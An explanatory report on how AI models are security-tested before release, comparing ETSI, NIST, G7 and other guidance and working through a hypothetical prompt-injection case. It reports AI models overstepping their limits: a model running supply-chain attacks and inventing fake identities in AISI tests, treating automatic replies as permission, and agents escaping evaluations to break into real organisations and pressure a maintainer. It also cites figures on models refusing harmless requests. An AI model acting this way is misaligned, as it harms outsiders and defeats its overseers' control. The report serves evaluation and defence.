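| 5.2.5-2 | Operators | shall | Test the system before deploying it, with support from the developer |
| 5.2.5-2.1 | Both | should | Use independent security testers with relevant technical skills |
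| 5.2.5-3 | Developers | should | Share the findings with operators |
| 5.2.5-4 | Developers | should | Check that outputs do not let others reconstruct private aspects of the model or its training data |
| 5.2.5-4.1 | Developers | should | Check that outputs do not give others unintended influence over the system |
| 5.4.1-2 | Developers | should | Treat a major update as a new version and test it again |

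The British code contains the same provisions, with the same verbs, under the numbers 9.1 to 9.4.1 and 11.2.

### What a developer can do and still conform

To claim conformity, a developer has to test the model before release, but it can use its own staff and decline to share the full findings. It can also skip the check for unintended influence, the provision closest to the attack on the bakery.

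Other provisions limit what a developer can keep to itself. Under 5.1.3-2, a developer that identifies a security threat it cannot resolve "shall" tell operators, and operators "shall" tell end-users. Norrland would have to tell Brask about the hidden text, and Brask would have to tell the bakery. The 2023 guidelines do not set out this chain as clearly. But the duty covers only threats that someone has identified. If Norrland had run a few easy tests and found nothing, it would have had nothing to report, so the provision gives a developer no reason to search harder.

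There is a fair case for recommending independent testers rather than requiring them, though it is weak for a company with Norrland's resources. The standard applies to individuals and small firms as well as to the largest companies, and few people have the necessary skills. It also already requires a second round of tests by operators, who must test the system themselves and rerun evaluations on any released model they intend to use. Operators have reason to look for faults because they will have to deal with the customers. But they usually know much less than the developer about how the model works, and they may be just as eager to launch the product.

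Provision 5.1.2-2, the nearest thing to a pass mark, says that developers and operators "shall" ensure that systems are designed and built to withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and system failure. Read literally, this would rule out Heron, which fails against 4 attacks in 1,000, and almost any other system built on a language model. Yet 5.1.3-4 acknowledges that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems even after people apply controls. "Withstand" must therefore mean something less than "never fail", but the standard does not specify how much less. Provision 5.1.3-1.3 lets operators consider cost and their "corporate risk tolerance" when they choose controls, so each operator sets its own limit.

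The standard supports only the claim that an organisation that conforms has followed a sensible set of procedures, and that its customers can ask for evidence that it did. Some of the publicity therefore seems overstated. In the announcement from ETSI (2026), Scott Cadzow, who chairs the committee that wrote the standard, says the work behind it gives organisations "full confidence" in the security and resilience of their AI systems.

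The standard has weaker testing requirements for updates than for first releases. It only recommends retesting after a major update, and it does not define "major". When Norrland put Heron into its coding assistant in June and let it run code, it could have described the change as an update to an existing product. Norrland would still have had to reconsider the threats, because 5.1.3-1.1 requires this whenever a new setting or configuration option introduces security risks, but it could have conformed by analysing the new risk without retesting. A customer could reply that the assistant with Heron was a newly released system and needed testing under 5.2.5-1, and the text supports either reading.

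The standard covers internal use as well as public launches. It counts an organisation's own employees as end-users, and it treats a company that builds a model and installs it in its own offices as both developer and operator. Norrland would apparently have to test Heron before giving it to its own staff. The standard is not designed for academics whose systems are only for research and will never be put into use.

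It offers much less to people who neither use a system nor run it. ETSI calls them "affected entities", and its main recommendation on their behalf is that developers and operators should support them during and after a security incident. The bakery counts as an end-user because it is Brask's customer, but a supplier left unpaid because the money went to a fraudster would have to rely on this recommendation.

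### Examples of tests, and how to check conformity

ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025) gives examples of "appropriate" testing. The guide dates from May 2025, so ETSI wrote it for the earlier technical specification, but the testing provisions are substantially the same. It applies each provision to several types of product and tells developers to choose tests based on the threats they have identified.

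A company with a chatbot that accepts PDF files, for example, should test whether someone can hide instructions in a file. It should also check for the common weaknesses in language-model applications listed by OWASP, a software-security non-profit. A company with a fraud detector should try to disguise fraudulent transactions to get past it. The developer of a large language model should run more tests, including attempts to bypass the model's refusals, extract the model, make it repeat its training data, and provoke biased or unethical output. Some of these tests look like the safety and fairness tests that NCSC and CISA had placed outside their scope, a boundary that seems to have been hard to maintain when listing specific tests.

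Under the guide, developers that publish weights should run the same tests as the developer of a hosted model and publish a summary of the findings alongside the weights. A small organisation can combine simple red teaming by its own staff with help from volunteers in the open-source community, and hire outside experts if it can afford them. The standard itself states only that some provisions are less applicable to open-source models. The guide's examples are more helpful, but they are suggestions, and the examples for testing give no maximum acceptable number of successful attacks.

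Another companion document, ETSI TS 104 216, "Conformance assessment for AI", is meant to explain how to evaluate AI systems against the standard. It was still in development when techUK described it after the standard was published. ETSI's *A world first* (2026), a May article on the standard and its history, mentions the implementation guide but not the assessment document.

Such a document could make conformity much easier to judge. It could specify, for example, which records a developer must produce to show that it tested a model, or how an assessor should treat tests that covered only some of the known threats. It would be less likely to set the missing pass mark, because an assessor checks whether an organisation has met the provisions as written. Provision 5.2.5-1 requires testing as part of an assessment process, so a developer whose model did badly in those tests has still met it.

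### Guidance with a wider scope

Guidance from other organisations covers more than attacks on AI systems. Some of it also directly addresses whether to release the model at all, a decision the security documents leave out.

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation whose members include technology companies, universities and campaign groups, released its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* for public comment in October 2023. A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many tasks. A developer chooses a description of its model's capability, from narrow to frontier, and a type of release, such as open or hosted access, and gets a list of recommended practices for that combination. The Partnership advised developers of frontier models to begin with staged and restricted access, and to consider open release only once they are confident in their safeguards.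 In 2024 it added separate work on managing the risks of open models.

This approach gives "appropriate" more content than the security guidelines do. Under it, Norrland could not use one set of practices for both the April chat app and the September weights. Much still depends on how a developer classifies its own model, and a company that wants to release quickly has a reason to classify its model as just below the frontier.

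The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published version 1.0 of its *AI Risk Management Framework* in January 2023. The framework is voluntary and covers safety, security, privacy, fairness and other qualities. It calls for an organisation to determine whether a system achieves its purpose and whether development or deployment should proceed, and to show that the remaining risk is within the organisation's risk tolerance. If the risk is unacceptable, the organisation should stop until it can manage the risk. This is a pass-or-fail rule, but NIST deliberately leaves each organisation to set the tolerance. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for a revision that would remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, which would alter the list of harms more than the decision procedure.

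NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1) is about people using capable models to cause serious harm, for example by developing weapons or carrying out cyber attacks. NIST issued the first draft in July 2024 and a second public draft in January 2025. In the drafts, NIST advises developers to anticipate how people could misuse a model, decide what level of risk would be unacceptable, measure the risk, and make sure it is under control before deployment. NIST also advises them to consider that they cannot recall published weights and that users can remove the safeguards.

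A developer that followed this procedure would have to commit to a limit before it saw the test results. Norrland might decide in February not to publish Heron's weights if the model gave substantial help to an inexperienced attacker. If the tests in August showed that it did, Norrland could still publish them, but it would have to abandon a limit it had written down. This improves on a rule that only requires testing, even though Norrland chooses the limit. Several companies have adopted thresholds of this kind, which raises the question of whether the thresholds are any good.

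The G7 countries' *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, from October 2023, covers the widest range of harms, including biological and other weapons, cyber attacks, bias, threats to democratic values, and models that copy themselves. It asks developers of advanced AI to combine internal testing with independent external testing, and to publish a transparency report for every significant new release. It also describes systems that pose substantial risks to safety, security or human rights as unacceptable, but sets no threshold for what counts as substantial. The code is voluntary. Since February 2025, companies have been able to report on how they apply it through a public framework run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

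The wider documents are better at making a developer face the decision to release, while the security documents are better at saying which company in a supply chain has to act. A developer could reasonably use both. If it says only that it "followed international guidance", its customers should ask which document it means, because the differences are considerable:

| Document | Harms covered | Tests named | Pass mark | Independent testing | Publication | Open weights |
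|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC and CISA, 2023 | Mainly attacks on AI systems | Benchmarking and red teaming, as examples | None | Not specified | Tell users about known limitations | No separate rules for publishing them |
| UK government code, January 2025, and ETSI EN 304 223, December 2025 | Mainly attacks on AI systems | Security testing; checks for reverse engineering and unintended influence | None; systems "shall" be built to withstand attacks | Recommended | Unresolved threats to operators and end-users; sharing test findings with operators recommended | Covered, though some provisions are "less applicable" |
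| Partnership on AI, October 2023 version | Safety, misuse and harm to society | Internal and external evaluation, red teaming | None | Recommended for frontier models | Public reporting and guidance for operators | Duties vary by release type; caution for frontier models |
| NIST *AI Risk Management Framework*, version 1.0, 2023 | Broad, including safety, security, privacy and fairness | Evaluation of each relevant quality | The organisation's own risk tolerance | Independent assessors or internal experts outside the development team | Mainly internal documentation | No separate rules |
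| NIST AI 800-1, second public draft, January 2025 | Serious deliberate misuse | Capability measurement and red teaming | A level of risk the developer sets in advance | Encouraged | Transparency about misuse risk | Account for removable safeguards and the impossibility of recall |
| G7 code, October 2023 | Very broad, from weapons to bias | Several methods, such as red teaming | No measurable limit | Part of the recommended testing | Transparency report for each significant release | No separate rules |

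## What can a security evaluation show before release?

Norrland's 1,000 attempts to redirect Heron with hidden text measured how easily an outsider could turn the model against its own users. They did not show whether Heron could help a criminal break into someone else's network, or whether it would break into one without being asked while working on a task. Developers use "security evaluation" for tests of all three, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

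### Three questions under one name

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is a useful example because several organisations tested it on all three questions.

A security evaluation can test whether people can attack the system, usually through prompt injection, the kind of attack that cost the bakery €9,000. Gray Swan, a company that builds automated red-teaming tools, tried 1,810 such attacks on Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an estimated 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed, averaged over the behaviours tested, compared with 27.0% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

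A security evaluation can also show whether the system can help an attacker. For *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular gave the model objectives to achieve against current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, without planting any weakness for it to find. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34.

A security evaluation can also test whether a system stays within its authorisation. OpenAI gave Sol and Astra extremely hard hacking exercises and planted a forbidden shortcut beside each real target. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol attacked the shortcut in 55.4% of cases and Astra never did. In its launch post, OpenAI reported a similar comparison as 48% for Sol and 0% for Astra. In the system card, it cautioned that the zero does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary, because the test involved only two planted services in unusually difficult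 exercises.

On these results, Astra is harder to hijack than Sol and much better at hacking. Whether it is "more secure" therefore depends on whether the speaker is asking about its resistance to hijacking or its hacking ability.

### One evaluation, step by step

OpenAI's evaluation of Astra's hacking ability and of the safeguards around it went through roughly the steps that most such evaluations do.

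The evaluation started with a **threat model**. OpenAI considered two routes to serious harm: a malicious person using Astra, and Astra taking a harmful action that nobody had authorised. It wrote down scenarios, such as a self-spreading attack on widely used software or an intrusion into the international financial system that costs billions. For each one, it asked whether Astra would reduce the skill, time or money an attacker needs. Testers are unlikely to test for a danger that is missing from the threat model. Gipiškis and colleagues regard overlooked risks as the key challenge, and suggest using checklists and hiring specialists who know about past incidents. They warn that their own long catalogue is incomplete.

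The testers then need a **test environment** where the model can act without hurting anyone. Small differences between this environment and the real world can change what a result means. In one test, OpenAI's experts asked Astra to break into a widely used web browser without giving it hints. Astra had a working attack after 29 hours, but the experts found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public version, which took another 12 hours.

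One **benchmark**, ExploitBench, consists of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. A model gets full marks for a flaw if any one of five attempts leads to complete control of the program. Astra scored 100%, so OpenAI suspected that some of the flaws had been in its training data. In one task, Astra could not exploit the flaw it was given, so it recalled and used a different published flaw. According to OpenAI's post on its preparations for the release, the company then built a second set of 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra still did far better than Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Astra could evidently exploit flaws it had not seen in training, but ExploitBench can no longer measure improvement because later models cannot score above 100%.

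OpenAI's **red teaming** used automated attackers to search for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. One part of this work used an estimated 200,000 hours of processor time. The attackers could read Astra's private reasoning and OpenAI's internal safeguard policies, which gave them an advantage over real criminals. They found new jailbreaks that produced help with writing attack code, and OpenAI added protections against them. Four outside companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which require an attack to unlock forbidden behaviour and leave the model able to do the work. This result doesn't rule out jailbreaks that meet only some of those criteria.

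A **test of safeguards** has to count both the harmful requests a model answers and the harmless ones it refuses, because a filter that blocked everything would stop every attack. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, sent Astra requests that it thought a model should refuse and others that were harmless. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol, and answered 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%. The safeguards had become stricter, but they also blocked more legitimate requests.

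OpenAI published the system card on the day of the release, leaving out details that might help attackers, and revised it on 9, 22 and 29 September. One revision corrected health scores from a test that OpenAI had set up wrongly. Another expanded the warnings that a lack of observed failures proves little. It is therefore worth checking the version before quoting a system card.

After each repair, testers **retest** the model by repeating the old attacks to check that the repair works and that later changes have not undone it. They also try variations, since a repair may block only the exact wording reported. OpenAI did both and found that neither the known cyber jailbreaks nor the variations produced a successful attack on ExploitBench.

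### The arithmetic of a clean result

Suppose Norrland repairs Heron and runs 300 new attempts with hidden text, and none succeeds. Heron may still be vulnerable, because a model with a low failure rate can easily get through 300 attempts by luck.

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This chance is 5% when *p* is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1%. So if Heron's true failure rate were above roughly 1%, Norrland would have had less than a 1-in-20 chance of a clean result. Statisticians call this 1% the 95% upper confidence bound, and it is approximately 3 divided by the number of clean trials.

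The clean result is no better than the result before the repair. Four failures in 1,000 attempts give an upper bound on the failure rate of about 0.9%, slightly lower than the bound from 300 attempts with no failures. To show that the repair had helped, Norrland would need to run a much longer test or rerun the attacks that used to work.

An attacker can also try more than once. At a failure rate of 1%, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The table shows the highest failure rate consistent with a test that found no failures, so the true rate may be lower.

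| Attempts in the test, none successful | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 attacks at that rate | Chance in 10,000 attacks at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% | Over 99.9% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |

All of this assumes that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, which is seldom true. Attackers learn from their failures, and once something works they repeat it and tell others. The attempts in a test can also be too similar. If Norrland's 300 documents are rewordings of a single trick, they may provide little more evidence than one document would. Failures in ordinary use can be linked too. Thousands of customers may receive the same invoice template, and a phrase in it that causes Heron to make an error in one account will then cause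 the same error in all of them.

Gray Swan's 8.5% shows how much depends on this assumption, because the published average is consistent with two different patterns of failure. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the figure would imply about 0.6% per attempt, and an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed about 45% of the time. But if Astra always fails in 8.5% of the situations and never in the rest, the extra attempts would not help an attacker in a situation chosen at random, while an attacker who knew the weak situations would succeed on the first try.

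Some measures avoid the problem by measuring the attacker's effort. In one test, OpenAI used attackers that adapt to the model's answers, and counted Astra as successful only if it resisted every attempt within a given budget. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, records how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across many forbidden requests. According to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, AISI reported in December 2025 that this time had risen from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. AISI had still found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested.

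### AISI's test of Astra before release

AISI also examined whether Astra would stay within its authorisation. It placed the model in very difficult simulated cybersecurity exercises, where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models generated the responses to Astra's actions, so Astra could not reach any real system. AISI had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that block hacking.

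Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, meaning it tried to reach its target by tampering with software made by someone outside the exercise. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra invented identities to deceive the simulated software developers and posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

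OpenAI's system card gives a different figure from AISI's work, 60 of 499 runs (12%). The news report does not explain the difference, which may come from different scenarios or definitions of an attack. Neither figure should be quoted as the overall rate at which Astra oversteps.

The card also reports that the count fell from 60 in 499 to 2 in 500 after AISI rewrote the instructions to rule out internet use more explicitly. This is probably the most useful finding for operators, who can easily write clear limits into their own instructions. Such limits are still not a guarantee, since 2 failures in 500 are compatible with a true failure rate of about 1.3%.

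Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, which the two older models never did. It received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. A test that counted only requests for permission would have ranked Astra as the most careful of the three models. At a company like Brask, a confirmation step protects customers only if a person answers the request.

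AISI chose situations that were likely to provoke the behaviour, and the public version has classifiers designed to block it, so the 29.2% is not an estimate of how often the released product will attack a stranger during security tasks. The result implies that the protection depends heavily on those classifiers, but the test could not measure how well they work because they were switched off. OpenAI has added a monitor that checks for unauthorised actions and can stop a conversation, but it acknowledges that the monitor may miss some of them and that harm can happen before the monitor acts.

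OpenAI's planted shortcuts and AISI's simulated internet both tested whether Astra would exceed its authority. The rate was 0% in OpenAI's test and 29.2% in AISI's. These results don't contradict each other, because the tests used different boundaries, but a reader who had seen only OpenAI's launch post would have expected a much lower rate from AISI. AISI built its test from incidents that had already happened, and it describes detecting entirely new kinds of failure as an urgent and unsolved problem.

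### Successes and failures in tests of ability

If a model completes a difficult attack during testing, testers know it is capable of that attack. A failure is weaker evidence, because the model might have succeeded with different tools, a larger budget or different instructions.

In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberate way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would defeat it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, and that an infrastructure fault cut short one more. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A typical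 successful run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists many of the substantial qualifications to these results: AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms, some standard Windows protections were off, and the network was small and had no cloud services. A set-up error also let the models start further inside the network than AISI had intended. An NCSC official, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, cautioned that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. The results also don't show that a model could evade a capable security team.

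Even with those qualifications, Zero Energy showed an ability that AISI had not expected so soon. GPT-6 Astra had been on the market for three months by then, so neither OpenAI nor its customers could have had this result at release. An evaluation done at release is therefore better understood as a lower bound on what a model can do.

Tests of short, separate skills can also mislead by overstating the risk. AISI has a set of narrow tasks, such as working out what a program does without seeing its source code, and in April 2026 it was also using an easier simulated network called The Last Ones. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 passed an average of 71.4% of the expert-level tasks but completed the 32-step attack on the network in only 2 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 would therefore have been less helpful to a criminal attempting an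 entire intrusion than its score on the narrow tasks suggests.

### What the tests miss

A security evaluation may miss abilities that a model has because testers fail to draw them out. Irregular saw no successful attacks by Astra on fully hardened targets, but OpenAI's own experts watched it break into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. OpenAI had let Astra run for many hours with up to 64 helper agents, which may explain the difference. If OpenAI had relied on Irregular's tests alone, it could have underestimated how dangerous Astra is.

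Trained refusals can also hide a model's abilities. On a set of questions about the practical know-how needed to create biological threats, Astra scored 63%, below the 80% that OpenAI uses as a warning level. Many of the wrong answers were refusals. When OpenAI counted those as correct, to be cautious, the score rose to 90%. Someone who got past the refusals would have a model that performs closer to 90% than to 63%, so the adjusted score is safer for judging the risk of misuse.

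Short testing windows can limit what an evaluation shows. Apollo Research, which looks for deception and sabotage by AI models, had three days with Astra. AISI could not complete some of its tests of whether people could monitor the model effectively. Apollo found low rates of misbehaviour but warned that they were not substantial evidence about the model either way. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, which Apollo and AISI both gave as a reason for caution.

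The version that evaluators test can differ from the one that ships. Apollo tested a near-final version of Astra, and AISI tested one without its classifiers. Customers do not all get the same product either. OpenAI's new monitor does not cover one of the company's programming interfaces, and on another it can flag some requests but cannot pause the conversation. At the end of September OpenAI added "dots", agents that run continuously and use Astra. An evaluation of Astra in a chat window would provide little evidence about an agent that works unattended for days.

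Tests can contain errors. One biology test asked models to pick out the proteins that would bind to a target, but did not tell them that each question had exactly one right answer. Some early versions of the model worked this out from a label the testers had left in the software. OpenAI is retiring the test.

Testers can also miss a danger that only appears when several small flaws combine. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, and found two flaws in the released version that at first seemed useless to an attacker. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the CAISI team then combined them with a prompt injection and could take over the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI's own testing had not found this attack.

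### Why imperfect tests are still worth running

A sceptic could argue that security evaluations before release do more harm than good, because they miss serious problems and produce impressive numbers that make a careless release look responsible.

But tests can change what a developer does. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in August 2026, internal evaluations of Astra, together with expert assessments, led OpenAI to conclude that it could not rule out the highest level of cyber risk in its own framework. OpenAI tightened security around the model and paused internal work that did not meet the new rules. These steps did not require a precise estimate of how dangerous Astra was, only rough evidence that it might have reached that level.

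A test that misses many flaws can still reduce the risk considerably. Suppose there is a 20% chance that Heron has a serious flaw, and Norrland's testers would find such a flaw 70% of the time. Then there is a 14% chance that they find a flaw and can repair it before anyone is hurt. If they find nothing, the chance that Heron has a flaw falls from 20% to about 7%. Norrland would still be wrong to announce that Heron is safe, but it would be in a much better position than if it had not tested.

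Comparisons between models are often more reliable than the scores themselves, because a test that is too easy or too hard may be so for both models. But a test can also favor one model. In one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra resisted 91.5% of the cyber attacks and Sol only 59.0%. OpenAI points out that Sol was bound to do badly, because the test used attacks collected for their ability to beat its earlier models.

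The sceptic is right if Norrland would release Heron whatever the testers found, without repairing anything or warning anyone. In that case, the test could only serve as publicity.

### When the test itself reaches real organisations

Testers want to see what a model can do in realistic conditions, but in 2026 models broke into real systems during several tests. In July the model-sharing platform Hugging Face disclosed that autonomous agents had broken into its systems. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents had escaped from one of its internal cybersecurity evaluations. The same month Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests, after a configuration mistake left a test environment connected to the internet. Help Net Security also reports that, in September, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken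 into a Medicare statistics portal and opened files that were not public.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes an incident in AISI's own testing of seven models on simulated networks. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but it admits that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided, and only because somebody was alert.

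The agents were trying to complete the exercise, and AISI blames several features of its own test. It had left internet access on so that the agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters. Some instructions contained mistakes that made the task look impossible by legitimate means. OpenAI notes in its account of the incident that the instructions identified the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but did not explain how the agents were allowed to use the internet. The programmer Simon Willison wrote on his blog that the outcome was entirely unsurprising under these conditions, and that he was more surprised AISI had not restricted the agents' network access. The set-up explains much of the behavior but not all of it, because in some runs agents overstepped even though they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

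The runs were not independent either. One agent left public messages with advice for others working on the same exercise, and later agents found and used them. Ten runs out of 122 is therefore a poor estimate of how often an agent working alone would do such a thing.

AISI now plans to restrict internet access unless there is a specific reason for it, to watch evaluations while they run, and to check that every task can be solved in the intended way. Isolating a model can limit what a test shows about how it would act in the real world. AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off, and it tested Astra's restraint in a simulation, which protected outsiders but left doubt about whether Astra would show the same restraint outside the simulation. That trade-off seems reasonable, since the people whose systems the agents reached in July had never agreed to take part in a test.

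In October 2026 NIST, CISA and the US National Security Agency issued ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an agent, without being told to, undermines the rules or safeguards its operator has set during training or evaluation. According to ExecutiveGov's summary, the practices fall into five phases: preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting. Developers are advised to watch for unexpected activity, shut down unwanted behaviour, confirm that agents are contained before letting them resume work, and notify the government.

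AISI's handling of its July incident would look mixed against that list. Its security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped every run within about an hour. AISI later informed GitHub, where most of the activity had taken place, and published its findings. But the unauthorised actions had begun on 25 July, and AISI had no monitoring designed to catch them. It concedes that it was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models became more capable.

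## By what standard is the remaining risk acceptable?

Norrland has measured how often Heron obeys hidden instructions, and further tests might show that fraudsters would find it useful. Even with both results, somebody would still have to judge how much risk is too much before deciding whether to release the model. Gipiškis and colleagues call this arguably the hardest step in the safety engineering of general-purpose AI, because the judgment is both technical and moral. Engineers in older industries can often look up a limit in a standard that legislators have approved, but no such limit exists for new AI models. Gipiškis and colleagues argue that, under the EU's AI Act, a developer's engineers and managers should not settle the moral part alone, and that someone should investigate what society as a whole finds acceptable.

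### One release, four standards

Suppose Norrland fears one kind of disaster, an automated fraud that costs its victims €1 billion. Its analysts estimate a 1.5% chance each year that criminals will commit such a fraud with Heron, even with the safeguards in place. In two cases out of three, the criminals would have succeeded with some other model. The release therefore raises the yearly chance of the disaster by 0.5 percentage points, from 2.0% to 2.5%. Heron also brings its users and the wider public benefits worth €12 million a year. Four common standards give different verdicts on these figures:

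| Standard | What Norrland has to show | Verdict on Heron |
|---|---|---|
| Due process | It carried out the tests, reviews and approvals that its rules prescribe | Passes if it did, however large the risk |
| Fixed limit on residual risk, here 1% a year | The chance of a disaster involving Heron is below the limit | Fails, at 1.5% |
| Small marginal risk, here no more than 1 point a year | The release adds little to the danger that already exists | Passes, at 0.5 points |
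| Benefits exceed harms | The expected gain is larger than the expected loss | Passes if Norrland counts only the added risk (€5 million a year); fails if it counts every fraud committed with Heron (€15 million) |

The best argument for due process is that outsiders can check it. Nobody can observe a 1.5% chance, but an auditor can find out whether Norrland ran the tests on its list and who approved the results. But the rules that are easiest to check may not be the ones that matter most. According to Anthropic's (2026) policy history, the company disclosed in October 2024 that it had finished a round of evaluations three days late and that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The delay broke an exact rule but probably harmed nobody. The weaker testing could have concealed a dangerous ability, although Anthropic thought this unlikely. Careful people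 can also follow every step and still approve a dangerous release.

A fixed limit gives the public the same protection whatever other companies do, and it requires the developer to decide in advance what would stop a release. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has long treated a 1-in-10,000 chance of death per year as the most risk that an industrial activity should normally impose on a member of the public. Such limits work best where engineers have decades of failure records. AI developers have no comparable records of disasters, so the true risk behind Norrland's 1.5% estimate could be 0.1% or 10%. A strict limit can also do harm if it drives a careful developer out of the market and that developer's customers move to a careless one.

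Supporters of the marginal standard argue that a decision should depend on what it will change. If criminals can already commit the fraud with other tools, withholding Heron protects few people and deprives everyone else of its benefits. The main objection is that small additions to risk accumulate, and that a developer can excuse a release by pointing to dangers that it and its rivals have already created.

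Weighing benefits against harms is the only one of the four standards that fully counts the benefits lost by holding a model back, such as security teams using it to find software flaws. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes such a test, which requires the company to explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. But a total doesn't show who benefits and who is harmed. Most of Heron's €12 million might go to Norrland's customers, while the €1 billion loss would fall on people who never agreed to the risk. The company that makes the estimate also earns money from the release, and a modest change in the estimate can reverse the answer.

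### Measuring marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk with the release minus the risk without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a way to analyse it. They wrote about models with published weights, but the method suits any release. Basdevant and colleagues list its six steps, which Norrland could apply to the fraud as follows:

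1. Specify the threat. A small gang without programmers uses Heron to send convincing false invoices to thousands of firms.
2. Estimate the existing risk. Norrland finds out how often gangs already do this with other tools.
3. Examine the existing defences, such as email filters and banks' checks on new payees.
4. Gather evidence of the added risk. Norrland could give two similar groups of testers the same task, one with Heron and one with the tools already available, and compare their success.
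5. Ask how hard it would be to defend against the addition. Banks might be able to delay the first payment to any new account.
6. State the assumptions and the uncertainty.

A test showing that Heron can write a false invoice does not establish a marginal risk if other models write equally good ones. Heron could still add risk, though, by helping with a different part of the crime, such as moving the money. Kapoor and colleagues found that research had not adequately measured the marginal risk of open models for threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. They attributed some of the disagreement about misuse to studies that covered different steps and made different assumptions.

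The risk without the release is the hardest part to estimate, because nobody can observe what would have happened if Norrland had held Heron back. It also depends on the period Norrland considers. If a rival is certain to release an equivalent model in three months, Heron makes a difference only until then, and the risk it adds over the year falls from 0.5 points to about 0.125. Norrland's estimate of the risk it adds would then depend mainly on a guess about another company's plans.

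### How small additions accumulate

Suppose that Norrland's rule allows any release that adds no more than 1 percentage point to the yearly risk, and that Heron is the first of four models:

| Release | Yearly risk before | Yearly risk after | Added by this release | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heron | 2.0% | 2.5% | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Heron 2 | 2.5% | 3.0% | 0.5 points | 1.0 point |
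| Heron 3 | 3.0% | 3.5% | 0.5 points | 1.5 points |
| Heron 4 | 3.5% | 4.0% | 0.5 points | 2.0 points |

Every release passes, yet the yearly risk doubles from 2% to 4%. If it stayed at 4% for ten years, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 34% instead of 18%. A single release that added 2 points would have failed, so a developer could get a dangerous model approved by splitting the improvement across four releases. The same thing can happen unintentionally across four companies if each counts the risk added by earlier releases as part of the existing risk.

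One reply is to compare every release with a fixed baseline, the risk before Heron. With the same 1-point limit, Heron 2 would just pass and Heron 3 would fail. But the baseline becomes harder to use as it ages. Banks improve their checks and criminals find new methods, so Norrland would have to estimate what today's risk would be if none of its models existed. If the limit applied to the whole industry, the first companies to release would use up the allowance, which would encourage companies to rush.

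Another reply is to cap the total risk from all sources, for example at 3% a year. Heron 3 would break that cap. A cap on total risk protects the public more directly, but a developer could find that others had already pushed the total past it. Someone would also need the authority to divide the remaining allowable risk among companies.

A developer can at least judge all its own models together. Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must cover every model the company has released to the public and assess the absolute risk that remains after safeguards. These reports could reveal a gradual rise in risk within one company, but not a rise spread across four companies.

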